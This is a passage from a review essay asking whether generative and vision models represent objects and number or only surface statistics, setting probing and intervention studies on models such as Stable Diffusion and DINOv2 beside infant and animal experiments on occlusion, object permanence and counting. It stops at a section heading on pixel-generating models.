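# Do Generative Models Represent Objects and Their Number, or Only Surface Statistics?

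## What would it take for a model to represent an object or a number?

Generative models are computer programs that learn from large collections of pictures, video or text and then produce new material of the same kind. Their output is often convincing, but it also often contains mistakes that no photographer could make, such as the wrong number of things, one object in another's colour, or an object that disappears for good once something passes in front of it. Computer scientists, psychologists and philosophers disagree about why. A model may have internal states that stand for the separate objects in a scene and for how many there are, or it may only have learned which pixels and words tend to occur together.

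An image generator asked for cream pitchers on a shelf will usually produce a believable picture. If the prompt asks for twelve pitchers, or twenty, the pitchers still look believable but their number is usually wrong. In *Same Layout, Different Count*, Yue and Vance (2026) prompted five openly available generators, but no closed commercial ones, for everyday objects, and people who did not know the prompts counted the results. For requests between 12 and 30, the picture contained exactly the requested number in 0 to 21 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The generators did better on requests between two and eight, where a larger number in the prompt nearly always produced more objects.

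A generator may represent what a pitcher is even if it draws the wrong number of them. A person sketching a crowd will also get the number wrong, and we don't conclude that they can't tell people apart.

On the surface-statistics hypothesis, a generator has learned only regularities, such as which highlights go with glazed clay or which shapes tend to appear near the word "shelf". Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, call this "a long list of correlations" that reflects nothing of the process behind the data. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the case for this view using evidence that predates current generators. Image classifiers relied on texture more than shape, so scrambling a picture while keeping its local detail hurt them less than it hurt people. Networks that had learned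 the video game Breakout failed when someone shifted the paddle slightly. Greff et al. attributed these failures to networks' inability to combine scattered information into separate entities, and thought designers would have to build in mechanisms to encourage it.

The rival hypothesis is that models form object representations. An object representation is an internal state that stands for one particular thing, keeps it distinct from others, holds its features together and lasts while the thing is hidden. Photographs come from a world of objects, so a network trained hard enough to predict them may learn to represent objects because that is the most efficient way to do it. If so, the network would have at least part of a world model, which is an internal representation of the things in a situation and how they behave.

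Part of the dispute is about the word "represent". *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts its meanings in philosophy, neuroscience and computer science into three levels. At the loosest, a state represents anything it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A stricter usage also requires that the information matter to the system's goals and come in a form that later stages could easily use. The signal leaving the retina contains enough information to identify an object, but in a form too tangled to meet this requirement. The strictest usage counts only information that the system actually uses, so that changing the state changes what the system does. The paper does not rank the levels, since each suits a different kind of research. But the loosest level can't settle whether a model represents the number of pitchers, because the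 pixels of a finished picture carry full information about how many there are, and even a model built entirely from surface statistics would meet it.

### Four criteria

Objecthood is several abilities, and a model could have some of them without the rest.

Individuation means treating a scene as containing particular things, which takes more than recognising kinds. A model may register "pitchers" without registering any one pitcher. Hildebrandt, Lonnemann and Glauer (2020), in *Why Not Just Features?*, relay an analogy in which a logistician follows a company's trucks with pins on a map. Each pin stands for one truck wherever it drives, even if someone repaints it. Surface statistics should be enough to name the kinds of thing in a picture, and to trace the outline of one pitcher against a plain wall, because texture changes at the edge. But when two identical pitchers overlap, texture and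 kind are the same on both sides of the boundary, so a model that groups by similarity will tend to merge them.

Binding attaches each feature to the object that has it. Greff et al. illustrate the difficulty with fruit. Suppose a network has one set of units for colour and another for shape. A red apple beside a green pear activates the units for "red", "green", "apple" and "pear", and so does a green apple beside a red pear, so the network cannot distinguish the two scenes even though it detects every feature correctly. A model with this weakness can still correctly draw a yellow banana next to a red strawberry, because those fruits usually have those colours in the training pictures. The weakness appears when the prompt swaps the colours.

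Permanence is the expectation that an object continues to exist while it is hidden. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, give the example of a bird that flies behind a row of trees. An observer still knows roughly where it will come out, and would predict a different path for a squirrel, which moves in erratic jumps. A model without this expectation could probably still predict some reappearances, because videos in which a ball rolls behind a box mostly go on to show a ball on the other side, which is a regularity in pixels. Hildebrandt and colleagues point to networks that predict the next frames of a video from visual features, with no separate representation of objects, and whose predictions break down when the frames are shuffled. Such a network should struggle when the object stays hidden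 for a long time or moves while out of sight. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026), a set of tests for video generators, includes the second situation. An object goes into a container, the container moves, and the model has to infer the object's new position from the container's.

Number is how many things there are, whatever their kind, size or arrangement. A system could have the other three abilities without representing number, because it could keep three pitchers apart without having any state that means "three". A rough sense of quantity also doesn't require individuation, since a person can see that one heap of gravel is bigger than another without picking out individual stones. A model that relies only on surface statistics will produce the correct number when that number has a typical look, as with a pair of shoes or a dozen eggs in a carton. It will also produce a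 crowded picture for a large number word. It should fail when asked for an exact number of unfamiliar things in an irregular arrangement.

Testing for number is difficult because, as Hildebrandt and colleagues point out, every visible difference in number is also a difference in features. A picture of two ducks has more yellow and more edges than a picture of one. A correct answer on any single picture therefore proves little, and an experimenter has to vary size, spacing and kind while number stays fixed, then vary number while the others stay fixed. They extend this worry to infants, arguing, against the standard interpretation, that much of what psychologists have taken for object knowledge might be expectations about features alone.

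A model that passes a separate test for each criterion may still not combine the abilities being tested. Rutar and colleagues argue that existing benchmarks test isolated abilities and cannot detect whether a system combines them. The pin on the map is useful because the same pin shows the truck's identity and its position, and stays on the map when the truck enters a tunnel.

### Four kinds of model

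All the models discussed here are neural networks, which pass an input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, and the numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. If a model represents a pitcher, the representation has to be somewhere in the activations.

Most image generators work by diffusion. During training, a program adds random noise to pictures and the network learns to predict the noise, so that subtracting the prediction recovers something closer to the picture. To make a new image, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the text prompt influencing every step. Many generators, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image, and a second network turns the result into pixels. Yue and Vance used samplers that add no further randomness along the way,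 so the prompt and the starting noise determine the picture. An experimenter can therefore change "twelve" to "twenty-five", keep the noise, and attribute any difference to the word.

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. Usually, one network cuts the image into patches, small squares often 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A connecting layer converts these lists into the format in which a language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer piece by piece. The patches don't correspond to objects. A pitcher near the camera may cover dozens of patches, and one patch may contain the handle of one pitcher and the rim of another. Any grouping of patches into objects has to be learned.

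Video predictors receive part of a video and predict the rest. Many generate frames, often by diffusion, and are generative in the ordinary sense. Others, such as Meta's V-JEPA models, predict only internal features, the activations that a companion network would compute for the missing part of the video. Strictly speaking, these models are not generative, but they belong in the comparison because they are also trained to anticipate what happens next, without having to render every visual detail. Prediction error can be measured in features just as in pixels. If a ball rolls behind a screen and the screen lifts to show nothing, an experimenter can check whether the error increases.

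Text-only language models learn to predict the next word, or fragment of a word, from the text so far, so they encounter objects only through descriptions. When a story puts a key in a box and the box in a car, a model may keep an internal representation of the key, or it may rely on which words tend to follow which. Li and colleagues studied a simpler version of this situation by training a language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no rules and no picture of the board. The model learned to continue a game with a legal move almost every time. Removing a quarter of all possible games from the training data barely changed this, so memorised games cannot explain it.

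### Three kinds of evidence

Behavioural evidence is the easiest to collect. Researchers give the model an input and compare its output with what each hypothesis predicts, which works even for commercial models whose internals are secret. However, a model can answer correctly by relying on surface statistics, and some counting experiments suggest that it may also answer incorrectly when its internal state is correct.

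A probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from a model's activations. In *Beyond Surface Statistics*, Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) trained simple probes on Stable Diffusion to separate the main object from the background in the emerging image. At the last of fifteen steps, the probes scored 0.85 on average, where 1 is perfect overlap with a reference outline. The best score on the same network with random weights was 0.30, so the probe alone cannot account for the result. At the second step, when the image still looked like static to a human eye, a probe could already trace the object.

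A successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrate this with a toy experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained a network to judge whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. Then they inserted a c at a random later position in half of the strings. The c had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe on the network's activations could detect whether a string contained one, well above chance. Networks with fewer units kept less of this useless information, which suggests that large models carry a lot of it. A probe that reads "twelve" from an image generator might likewise be detecting information that the generator doesn't use.

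A probe can also detect the wrong property. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, gives the example of a probe that seems to locate the robot's target. If the target was a red mug in every training scene, the probe may only be locating the red mug. Testing the same probe, without retraining, on scenes with a different target would reveal this.

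An intervention goes further by changing the activations to see whether the output changes as predicted. Chen and colleagues adjusted Stable Diffusion's activations during the early steps until their probe placed the main object 90 to 120 pixels away, without changing the prompt or starting noise. The object mostly moved as intended in the finished pictures, where its median overlap with the new position was 0.69, compared with 0.46 in the unedited pictures. Li and colleagues similarly altered an Othello model's activations so that a probe read one disc as black instead of white, and the model's predicted moves shifted towards those that would be legal on the altered board. These results are evidence for representation in the strictest of the three senses. They do not settle whether Stable Diffusion represents objects, however, because Chen and colleagues moved a region of foreground, and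 two overlapping pitchers might well form a single region.

Interventions need care too, because a probe and a model may rely on different parts of the same activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many component features and removed them in groups. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped the model's output far more often than removing features that only the probe relied on. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but left the model's behaviour as it was.

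Some results fall between the two hypotheses. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports that a probe can reliably detect, from a vision model's activations, whether two patches belong to the same object, but it does not show that the model's performance on any task depends on this information. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026) found that this signal weakens as the patches get farther apart and partly tracks object class. The probe was about 13 percentage points worse at separating patches from two objects of the same class than patches from objects of different classes. Similarity between features accounted for less than half of that gap.

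## How are objects and number tested in infants and animals?

A five-month-old baby can't describe what it has seen and isn't good at reaching for things, so psychologists measure how long it looks at a display. In a habituation experiment, they show one display repeatedly until the baby's looking time has dropped, typically by half, and then change something. If looking time recovers, the baby has noticed the change. In a violation-of-expectation test, the baby watches something go out of sight and then sees either a possible or an impossible outcome. Longer looking at the impossible outcome counts as evidence that the baby expected the possible one.

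This inference can fail because babies also look longer for other reasons, such as novelty, partial familiarity or having more to look at. A good design makes the impossible event less interesting than the possible one in every other respect, and most of the disputes below are about whether a particular design did so. Researchers test video models with the same logic, using the model's prediction error in place of looking time.

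### Seeing one object behind another

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, tested whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden object as a single thing. Sixteen infants watched a black rod slide from side to side behind a wooden block that covered its middle. After the infants had habituated, the experimenters removed the block and alternated between a complete rod and two shorter pieces with a gap where the block had been. The infants looked much longer at the broken rod and showed little interest in the complete one, which should have seemed new to them if they had registered only the visible parts. Another sixteen infants, who had habituated to a display in which only the top piece moved, looked equally at both.

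When the rod stood still, infants no longer treated its ends as connected, although the ends were aligned and had the same colour. Rutar and colleagues describe related experiments in which three-month-olds separated two touching objects if the objects moved relative to each other. Other studies have found some sensitivity to proximity and connectedness at that age, but young infants still seem to rely mainly on motion. A system that groups by similar colour and texture would have joined the ends of the stationary rod. But common motion is also a regularity in the visual input, so the experiment shows which cue infants use but not why they use it.

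### A box behind a screen

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget found that infants younger than about nine months do not search for a toy under a cloth, and he concluded that the toy stops existing for them. But searching requires an infant to coordinate two actions, lifting the cloth and then grasping the toy. In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985), Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman designed a test that requires neither action.

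Twenty-one infants, about five and a half months old on average, habituated to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. Experimenters then placed a yellow box behind it. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box, stopped against it at 120 degrees and came back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, apparently passing through the box, which was still there when the screen returned. The infants looked reliably longer at the impossible event, although they had just seen the 180-degree swing many times and novelty should have drawn them to the shorter one.

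The full swing might simply be more interesting to watch, so another 22 infants saw the same movements with the box off to one side, where it blocked nothing. They had no overall preference, although those who saw the full swing first looked longer at it on the first pair of trials. In *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, Baillargeon (1987) later found the original effect at four and a half months, and at three and a half months only in infants who habituated quickly.

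Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, offered the simpler explanation that infants who have not finished taking in a display sometimes prefer the familiar to the new. Their model starts from a general level of looking time. It adds S if the screen's movement differs from the one the infant habituated to and subtracts S if it is the same. A similar term, B, covers whether the block is present. The model also adds P if the event is impossible and subtracts P if it is possible.

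Suppose looking time depends on whether the swing is new (S), whether the block is new (B) and whether the event is impossible (P). After habituation to the 180-degree swing with no block, the impossible event scores −S + B + P and the possible event scores +S + B − P, a difference of 2P − 2S. Infants could therefore look longer at the impossible event because impossibility surprises them (P is positive) or, even if P is zero, because they prefer familiar movements (S is negative). The 1985 result can't distinguish the two. Habituating other infants to the 120-degree swing with the block in place solves this problem. Their difference is 2P + 2S, so averaging the two groups cancels S and leaves P.

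Bogartz and colleagues ran a design of this kind with 36 infants and found that novelty and familiarity explained their looking times without P. In another experiment, with 52 infants, those who saw fewer familiarisation trials were more likely to prefer the familiar movement, as the researchers' account predicts. The side-box control partly answers this account, because a preference for the familiar swing should have appeared there too, and it did so only briefly. But because Bogartz and colleagues found no effect of impossibility, the rotating screen alone can't establish early object permanence.

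Psychologists also disagree about whether infants learn such expectations, which many attribute to an inborn "core system" for objects. In *Modeling infant object perception as program induction*, Fränken, Lucas and colleagues (2023) gave a general-purpose learning program ten frames from each of eight miniature worlds and had it search for short programs that explained the frames. It found programs that kept a block moving while something hid it, which suggests that a learner could acquire persistence from very little data. However, the search's basic operations already included shifting a whole shape sideways. The regularity was also harder to learn when the block never reappeared.

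### One object or two?

Individuating objects is possible without recognising their kinds, and infants seem to develop this ability earlier. *Infants' Metaphysics* (Xu and Carey, 1996) built on an experiment by Spelke and Kestenbaum that used two screens with a gap between them. An object came out from the far side of the left screen and went back, then an identical object came out from the far side of the right screen and went back. Nothing crossed the gap, so there had to be two objects. When the screens were removed, four-month-olds looked longer if there was only one object. Xu and Carey obtained the same result with ten-month-olds.

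Xu and Carey then used a single screen. An object such as a toy duck emerged from one side and returned, and then a ball did the same on the other side. An adult would conclude that there were two objects. When the screen was removed to reveal only one, twelve-month-olds looked longer, but ten-month-olds did not. Xu and Carey concluded that infants begin with a general notion of a physical object, which they follow by its location and path, and only later use kinds such as "duck" to work out how many things there are.

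Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, attributed younger infants' failure to the task, which requires them to compare one event (things emerging from behind a screen) with another (a stage with no screen). They argued that younger infants can use an object's features when they only have to check whether a single event is consistent, for example when a box disappears behind a screen too narrow to hide two objects and a ball comes out. The age at which infants begin to use features therefore depends on the test. Four-month-olds' success with two screens doesn't depend on features, because the two objects looked the same.

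### One doll plus one doll

Wynn (1992), in *Addition and subtraction by human infants*, tested infants on the number of hidden objects. In the first experiment, half of the 32 five-month-olds saw one doll on a small stage. A screen rose to hide the doll, and a hand put another doll behind it. The other half saw two dolls, then the screen, then a hand taking one doll away. For both groups, the screen then dropped to reveal one doll or two.

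Across this experiment and a smaller repetition, with 48 infants in total, the addition group looked for 13.0 seconds at one doll and 11.9 at two. The subtraction group looked for 9.6 seconds at one doll and 12.7 at two. Each group looked longer at the wrong answer, but the gap was nearly three times as large for subtraction. An infant who expected only that adding a doll would change something could also have passed, so Wynn tested 16 more infants on one plus one with outcomes of two or three dolls. They looked longer at three, and Wynn concluded that infants "possess true numerical concepts".

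The statistical evidence is fragile. Replication Index's *Baby Einstein* (2019), a blog post on the reliability of this research, puts the p-values of Wynn's first two experiments at .046 and .047, barely under the usual threshold of .05, and the second comes from the more lenient one-tailed test. Christodoulou, Lac and Moore (2017), in *Babies and Math*, pooled 12 studies with 550 infants and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation in Wynn's direction. Five tests for publication bias gave mixed results, and they thought there was probably a moderate amount but that the effect would survive it. The blog post argues that published effects tend to be inflated and that pooling them does not remove the inflation.

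Even if infants reliably look longer at the wrong number of dolls, they may not be calculating. In Wynn's first two experiments, the wrong answer was always the number of dolls they saw at the start, so a preference for the familiar would have produced the same pattern. Carey's (2002) *Evidence for numerical abilities in young infants* described Cohen and Marks's data supporting this idea as a strong challenge to Wynn's interpretation. Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed later experiments that gave infants much more time with the dolls beforehand. Two still found longer looking at the wrong answer, while others had mixed results. In one of these, Moore and Cocas's (2006) *Perception Precedes Computation*, girls and boys behaved differently, and the boys did not behave as Wynn would have predicted. Christodoulou and colleagues concluded that familiarity alone probably cannot explain the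 effect. Wynn's third experiment supports this conclusion, since neither two nor three dolls matched the starting display.

Total area is a harder problem, because two dolls also have twice the surface area of one. Wynn acknowledged this but thought number was the likelier explanation. Feigenson (2002) separated area from number by changing the objects' sizes, and found that infants responded to changes in total surface area but not in number, both in ordinary habituation tests and in a version of Wynn's task. But Simon, Hespos and Rochat, in *Do infants understand simple arithmetic*, replicated Wynn's result and found that infants reacted to the wrong number of dolls whether or not one character had changed into another behind the screen. That fits Xu and Carey's young infants, who tracked how many things there were but paid little attention to what they were. The safest reading is that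 five-month-olds keep some record of each hidden doll, including its rough size, and notice when the stage doesn't match, which they could do without representing "two".

### A system for small sets

In *The Representations Underlying Infants' Choice of More*, Feigenson, Carey and Hauser (2002) measured infants' choices instead of their looking times. An experimenter dropped crackers one at a time into two opaque containers, and infants of 10 and 12 months crawled to the one they wanted. Each infant chose only once, so none could learn the answer by trial and error. Hauser and Carey had earlier given rhesus monkeys the same kind of choice, using apple slices in boxes. The table shows both results, with a dash for comparisons that the experimenters did not run.

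| Comparison | Ratio of larger to smaller | Infants who chose the larger number | Rhesus monkeys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 v 2 | 2.0 | 26 of 32 | chose the larger |
| 2 v 3 | 1.5 | 26 of 32 | chose the larger |
| 3 v 4 | 1.3 | 13 of 28 | chose the larger |
| 2 v 4 | 2.0 | 8 of 16 | – |
| 3 v 6 | 2.0 | 6 of 16 | – |
| 4 v 5 | 1.25 | – | no preference |
| 4 v 6 | 1.5 | – | no preference |
| 4 v 8 | 2.0 | – | no preference |
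| 3 v 8 | 2.7 | – | no preference |

Success depends on whether either set exceeds a limit, which is three for infants and four for monkeys, and not on the ratio between the sets. Infants managed 2 against 3 but not 2 against 4, which ought to be easier if ratio mattered, and monkeys failed at 3 against 8. Barner (2008) reports that most infants fail even at 1 against 4.

Psychologists explain this with object files. An object file is a temporary mental record of one particular thing. The mind opens one file per object and can keep only three or four open at once. Adults show a similar limit when they follow moving objects or subitize (recognise the size of a small set at a glance). Number is only implicit in how many files are open, because no single symbol in this system means "three". A creature can compare two sets by matching their files one to one.

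Feigenson and colleagues tested several other explanations for infants' failure to choose six crackers over three. When the crackers stayed in view on trays, 13 of 16 infants went for the six, so they weren't simply satisfied with three. Longer presentation time didn't seem to explain the failure either, because infants still tended to choose two crackers over one when the experimenter lowered each cracker in, lifted it out and lowered it in again. Offered one huge cracker or two small ones with half its area in total, 12 of 16 infants took the huge one, and when the total areas were equal they had no preference. Infants were therefore choosing the most food, but amount of food can't explain the limit, because six crackers contain twice as much as three. The most likely explanation is that infants open a file for each cracker, attach its size to the file and compare the totals.

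Chicks can do something similar within days of hatching. In 2009, Rosa Rugani and colleagues reared chicks with five identical small objects, and the chicks became attached to them. At three or four days old, the chicks watched three of the objects disappear behind one screen and two behind another, and they tended to go to the screen that hid three. They still did so when the experimenters matched the two sets for total surface area or total perimeter. In another test, the experimenters moved some of the objects from one screen to the other, one at a time and in full view. The chicks went to the screen that had more objects at the end, even when it had started with fewer. Since the chicks had only a few days' experience, the result favours an ability that needs little learning, at least in a species whose young walk and feed themselves from the first day.

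### The approximate number system

Object files cannot represent large sets. Xu and Spelke (2000), in *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants*, habituated 16 six-month-olds to pictures of either 8 or 16 dots and then showed them both numbers. During habituation, the 8-dot and 16-dot pictures had the same average total dot area, brightness and outline length, but different densities. In the test pictures, density and dot size were the same and total area differed, so infants attending to area or density would have had no consistent reason to prefer the new number. Twelve of the 16 infants looked longer at the new number, and looking times averaged 6.2 seconds for the new number and 4.7 for the old one. Another 16 infants, tested on 8 against 12 dots, showed no preference.

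The approximate number system estimates quantity with an error that grows in proportion to the number, so success in comparing two sets depends on their ratio and not on their size. Suppose the system's estimate of n items follows a bell curve centred on n with a standard deviation of 0.15n, and a person reports the nearest whole number. The answer is exactly right if the estimate falls within half an item of n.

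- At 3 items, the standard deviation is 0.45. Half an item is 1.11 standard deviations, and the estimate falls inside that range about 73 per cent of the time.
- At 10 items, the standard deviation is 1.5, half an item is only a third of it, and the answer is right about 26 per cent of the time.
- At 20 items, the standard deviation is 3 and the answer is right about 13 per cent of the time.

Accuracy declines smoothly as the number of items increases. The same calculation gives about 60 per cent accuracy at four items, yet adults hardly ever misjudge four things in plain view. This is one reason to think a separate system handles small sets.

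How easily two sets of a and b objects can be told apart depends on the difference between the numbers divided by the combined noise. If the noise in each estimate is 0.15 times the number, this is (b − a) / (0.15√(a² + b²)). The result is 1.85 for both 8 against 12 and 80 against 120, because multiplying both numbers by ten does not change it. For 8 against 16 it is 2.98. With this much noise, six-month-olds would tell 8 from 12 about 97 per cent of the time. They are not that reliable, so their noise must be far higher than 0.15.

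The two systems don't by themselves explain why infants can tell 8 dots from 16 but can't choose 4 crackers over 2. Xu and Spelke suggest that infants track each object individually when there are few, and attend to the set as a whole only when there are too many to track. That would also explain why infants often respond to area in experiments with one, two or three objects, since size is a property of each object while number is a property of the set.

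The evidence that infants discriminate between numbers is weaker for large numbers than for small ones. Smyth and Ansari (2020), in *Do infants have a sense of numerosity?*, examined the distribution of p-values across published studies, which looks different when a literature reflects real effects than when it reflects selective reporting. They found real evidence for both abilities, but the studies of large numbers needed replication with bigger samples.

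These signatures are useful for studying models because the pattern of errors across numbers can narrow down the mechanism, which a single accuracy score can't do. A sharp drop in accuracy after four suggests a limit on how many objects can be tracked individually, while errors that spread steadily as the number grows suggest estimation.

### Learning to count

Neither system can represent exactly twelve. Children acquire that ability through counting, and it takes them a long time. In the give-N task, an experimenter asks a child for a certain number of toys from a pile. Many children of two and a half can recite the numbers up to ten, but hand over one toy when asked for one and a random handful when asked for any other number. Psychologists call these children one-knowers. Some months later they can also reliably give two, then three, and sometimes four. To reach a knower-level, a child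 usually has to give the right number on most requests for it and not give that number when asked for others. A child who always hands over two toys doesn't know what "two" means. Asking an image generator for a given number of objects is a version of the same task.

At around three and a half or four, children stop advancing one number at a time and can give any number of objects within their counting range. To find out which early system makes this possible, Le Corre and Carey (2007) asked three- and four-year-olds to estimate the size of sets without counting. Children connected the words "one" to "four" with small sets before they understood counting, and their estimates in that range did not have the proportional error of the approximate number system. They connected larger number words with approximate quantities only about six months after they understood counting. This evidence suggests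 that children do not get their first exact number words from a rough sense of quantity.

Researchers usually describe what the child has worked out using five principles that Rochel Gelman and Randy Gallistel set out in 1978. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026) turned these principles into tests for vision-language models in *Give the Model a Finger*.

- One-to-one correspondence: each item gets exactly one number word.
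- Stable order: the words always come in the same sequence.
- Cardinality: the last word gives the size of the whole set.
- Abstraction: any collection of things can be counted.
- Order irrelevance: the total is the same whichever item comes first.

A child may follow some of the five counting principles and not others. One who points at five toys and counts them correctly, but starts counting again when asked "so how many are there?", follows one-to-one correspondence but not cardinality. Abstraction depends on deciding what counts as an item. Xu and Carey give the example of a pack of cards, which can be counted as 52 cards or four suits. Children who have mastered all five principles still make mistakes with large or untidy collections, skipping items or counting them twice. They do better when they touch each item or when the items are in rows.

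## Do vision models group the parts of a picture into objects?

DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, divides a 518-by-518-pixel picture into 1,369 patches and tags each with its position. In a photograph of two mugs, a vision model has to distinguish the patches that belong to one mug from those that belong to the other.

Peters and Kriegeskorte (2021), in *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks*, doubted that the image-recognition networks of the time grouped the parts of a picture into objects. They were writing about convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels through fixed filters. They distinguished "things", which the mind picks out one by one, from "stuff", which it summarises by overall texture and material, and argued that these networks "represent things as stuff".

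Many newer vision models are transformers, in which every patch of the image can exchange information with every other through attention. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every patch, a query and a key, and multiplies one patch's query by another patch's key. The larger the product, the more information passes from the second patch to the first. Patches interact only through attention, so any grouping into objects has to be a relation between patches, and researchers can look for it one pair at a time.

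### The same-object probe

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, trained probes to judge whether two image patches belong to the same object. They ran photographs in which people had outlined the objects through a model with fixed weights, and gave each probe the activations for two patches at a time. They compared several kinds of probe, because the kind that succeeds indicates what form the information takes.

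A linear probe on a pair of patches gives each patch a score and adds the two scores. If patches on the left mug score *p* and patches on the right mug score *q*, two left-mug patches total 2*p* and two right-mug patches total 2*q*. A mixed pair totals *p* + *q*, which is halfway between them, so any threshold that accepts both same-mug pairs also accepts the mixed pair.

A quadratic probe multiplies the two patches' activations instead. If left-mug patches have the value +1 on some feature and right-mug patches have −1, the product is +1 for any same-mug pair and −1 for any mixed pair. In general, the probe computes *x*ᵀ*Wy* + *b*, where *x* and *y* are the two lists of activations and *W* is a learned grid of weights that determines which features to compare. Attention also compares patches using a product of this kind, so the next layer could use the information directly. The information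 is therefore close to being represented in the stricter sense that Baker and colleagues describe, which requires a form that later stages can easily use.

A third probe identified the kind of object in each patch and then compared the kinds. It would score well even if the model recognised "car" and "road" but could not tell one car from another.

The quadratic probe did best from the middle layers onward, and reached 90.2 per cent accuracy on DINOv2-Large. A probe that always answered "different" would score 72.6 per cent, because most pairs of patches come from different objects. A threshold on the distance between the two patches' embeddings scored 77.2 per cent. The quadratic probe made about two-thirds fewer errors than always answering "different". It also beat the probe based on kinds, which suggests that the model encodes more than the kind of object in each patch.

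The result depends on how the model was trained. DINOv2 was trained to match its outputs for different crops of the same picture. A network trained to label photographs scored 84.2 per cent, CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions, scored 82.9 per cent, and MAE, which was trained to reconstruct the pixels of hidden patches, scored 76.3 per cent. Li and colleagues suggest that matching crops encourages a network to learn features that stay the same across an object.

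They also built a harder picture containing two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2's early layers, the probe grouped patches that looked alike. In the middle layers it increasingly picked out the individual car, and in later layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one. The model can't separate exact duplicates without position information, because identical patches would have the same queries and keys, and attention would return the same result for both. A probe for each patch's position became markedly less accurate at layer 21 of 24, which fits the idea that the model drops position after using it to separate objects.

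Li and colleagues tested whether the model uses this signal by shuffling the component of the activations that the probe reads at layer 18 among the patches. They retrained a simple classifier to outline individual objects from the altered activations, and the overlap between its outlines and the human ones fell from 35.1 to 28.2 per cent. The shuffle also raised the model's error on its own training task from 0.618 to 0.675. Replacing each patch's component with the average for its true object raised the overlap to 37.0 per cent.

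This is better evidence than a probe alone, but shuffling also scrambles anything else encoded in the same component, so the loss may not be due to the same-object signal. Attention in the middle layers was only weakly correlated with the probe's score (about 0.16 to 0.20), as expected if attention has many other uses.

### How far the grouping reaches

Two random patches from one object usually lie close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking the far ends of anything. Singal trained probes on equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs and measured how often they linked two patches of one object at various distances. The results fit a simple curve:

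P(same | *d*) = *a*·e^(−*d*/λ) + *c*

Here *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and *c* is a floor that does not depend on distance. For DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, λ was about 5.5 patches and *c* about 0.43 on one set of photographs. The probability of linking two patches was 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. At 15 patches, only about 7 per cent of the distance-dependent part remains, so the signal is almost entirely the floor. A probe trained on balanced pairs should give 0.5 when there is no evidence either way, so an average of 0.44 leans slightly towards treating the two ends of a large object as different things.

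Singal found the decline in DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP. All three types of probe tried on the DINO models showed it, although its size varied between probes. Accuracy on same-object pairs fell from 97.5 per cent for objects of two to four patches to 61.6 per cent for objects of 64 or more. Object size was not the main cause, because accuracy was almost the same for large and small objects when Singal compared pairs at equal distances.

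Some decline with distance is expected, since nearby patches tend to look alike. The floor is more informative, because it seems to reflect class. In a second set of photographs, the probe was worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, by 10.5 points overall and by 27.8 points among objects smaller than 24 patches. The short-range signal can cover objects that small, so this gap is largest where grouping works best.

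The two studies differ on where in DINOv2 grouping by class overrides grouping by object. In the picture of red cars, later layers merged objects of one class. Singal found the largest same-class penalty, 13.5 points, in the middle of the network, and only 4.0 points in the last layer. Neither study settles the question, because the first relied on a few constructed pictures and Singal compared four layers in an analysis he calls exploratory.

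These findings weaken the claim that the models represent objects. The same-object signal links an object's parts mainly over short distances, and it is least reliable at separating neighbours of the same kind, the case that best distinguishes objects from surface statistics. Still, the signal reflects more than similar appearance. The closest equivalent in psychology may be what Peters and Kriegeskorte call proto-objects, tentative groupings tied to a place in the visual field. People form these before they select a few for lasting object files.

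A short range might matter less if links can chain, connecting one patch to a neighbour and that neighbour to the next. In *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans*, Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2023) built a model of human vision in which attention spreads through an object from patch to similar patch. It was better than models built on convolutional networks at predicting how long people take to decide whether two dots lie on the same object. With chaining, though, a single false link between two touching pitchers could merge them into one object.

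Adeli, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran a larger version of the two-dot test in *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers*. They showed 72 students photographs in which one object overlapped another. The distance between the dots was the same whether they lay on one object or two, so the students could not answer from distance alone. They were right 90 per cent of the time. When both dots were on one object, moving them farther apart slowed the students down but barely changed their accuracy (92 per cent for close dots, 90 for far ones).

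A small network trained on DINOv3's activations scored 91.9 per cent on the same pairs, where guessing would score 50. The activations also predicted which pairs people were slow to judge, with a correlation 83 per cent as high as the variation between people allows. People were slower when the dots were far apart on one object and when several objects of the same kind were present. Singal's signal weakens in much the same conditions, so its fading doesn't rule out a human-like process. But people can still get a difficult pair right by taking longer, which a transformer can't do because its number of layers is fixed.

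### Models that learn to produce pixels

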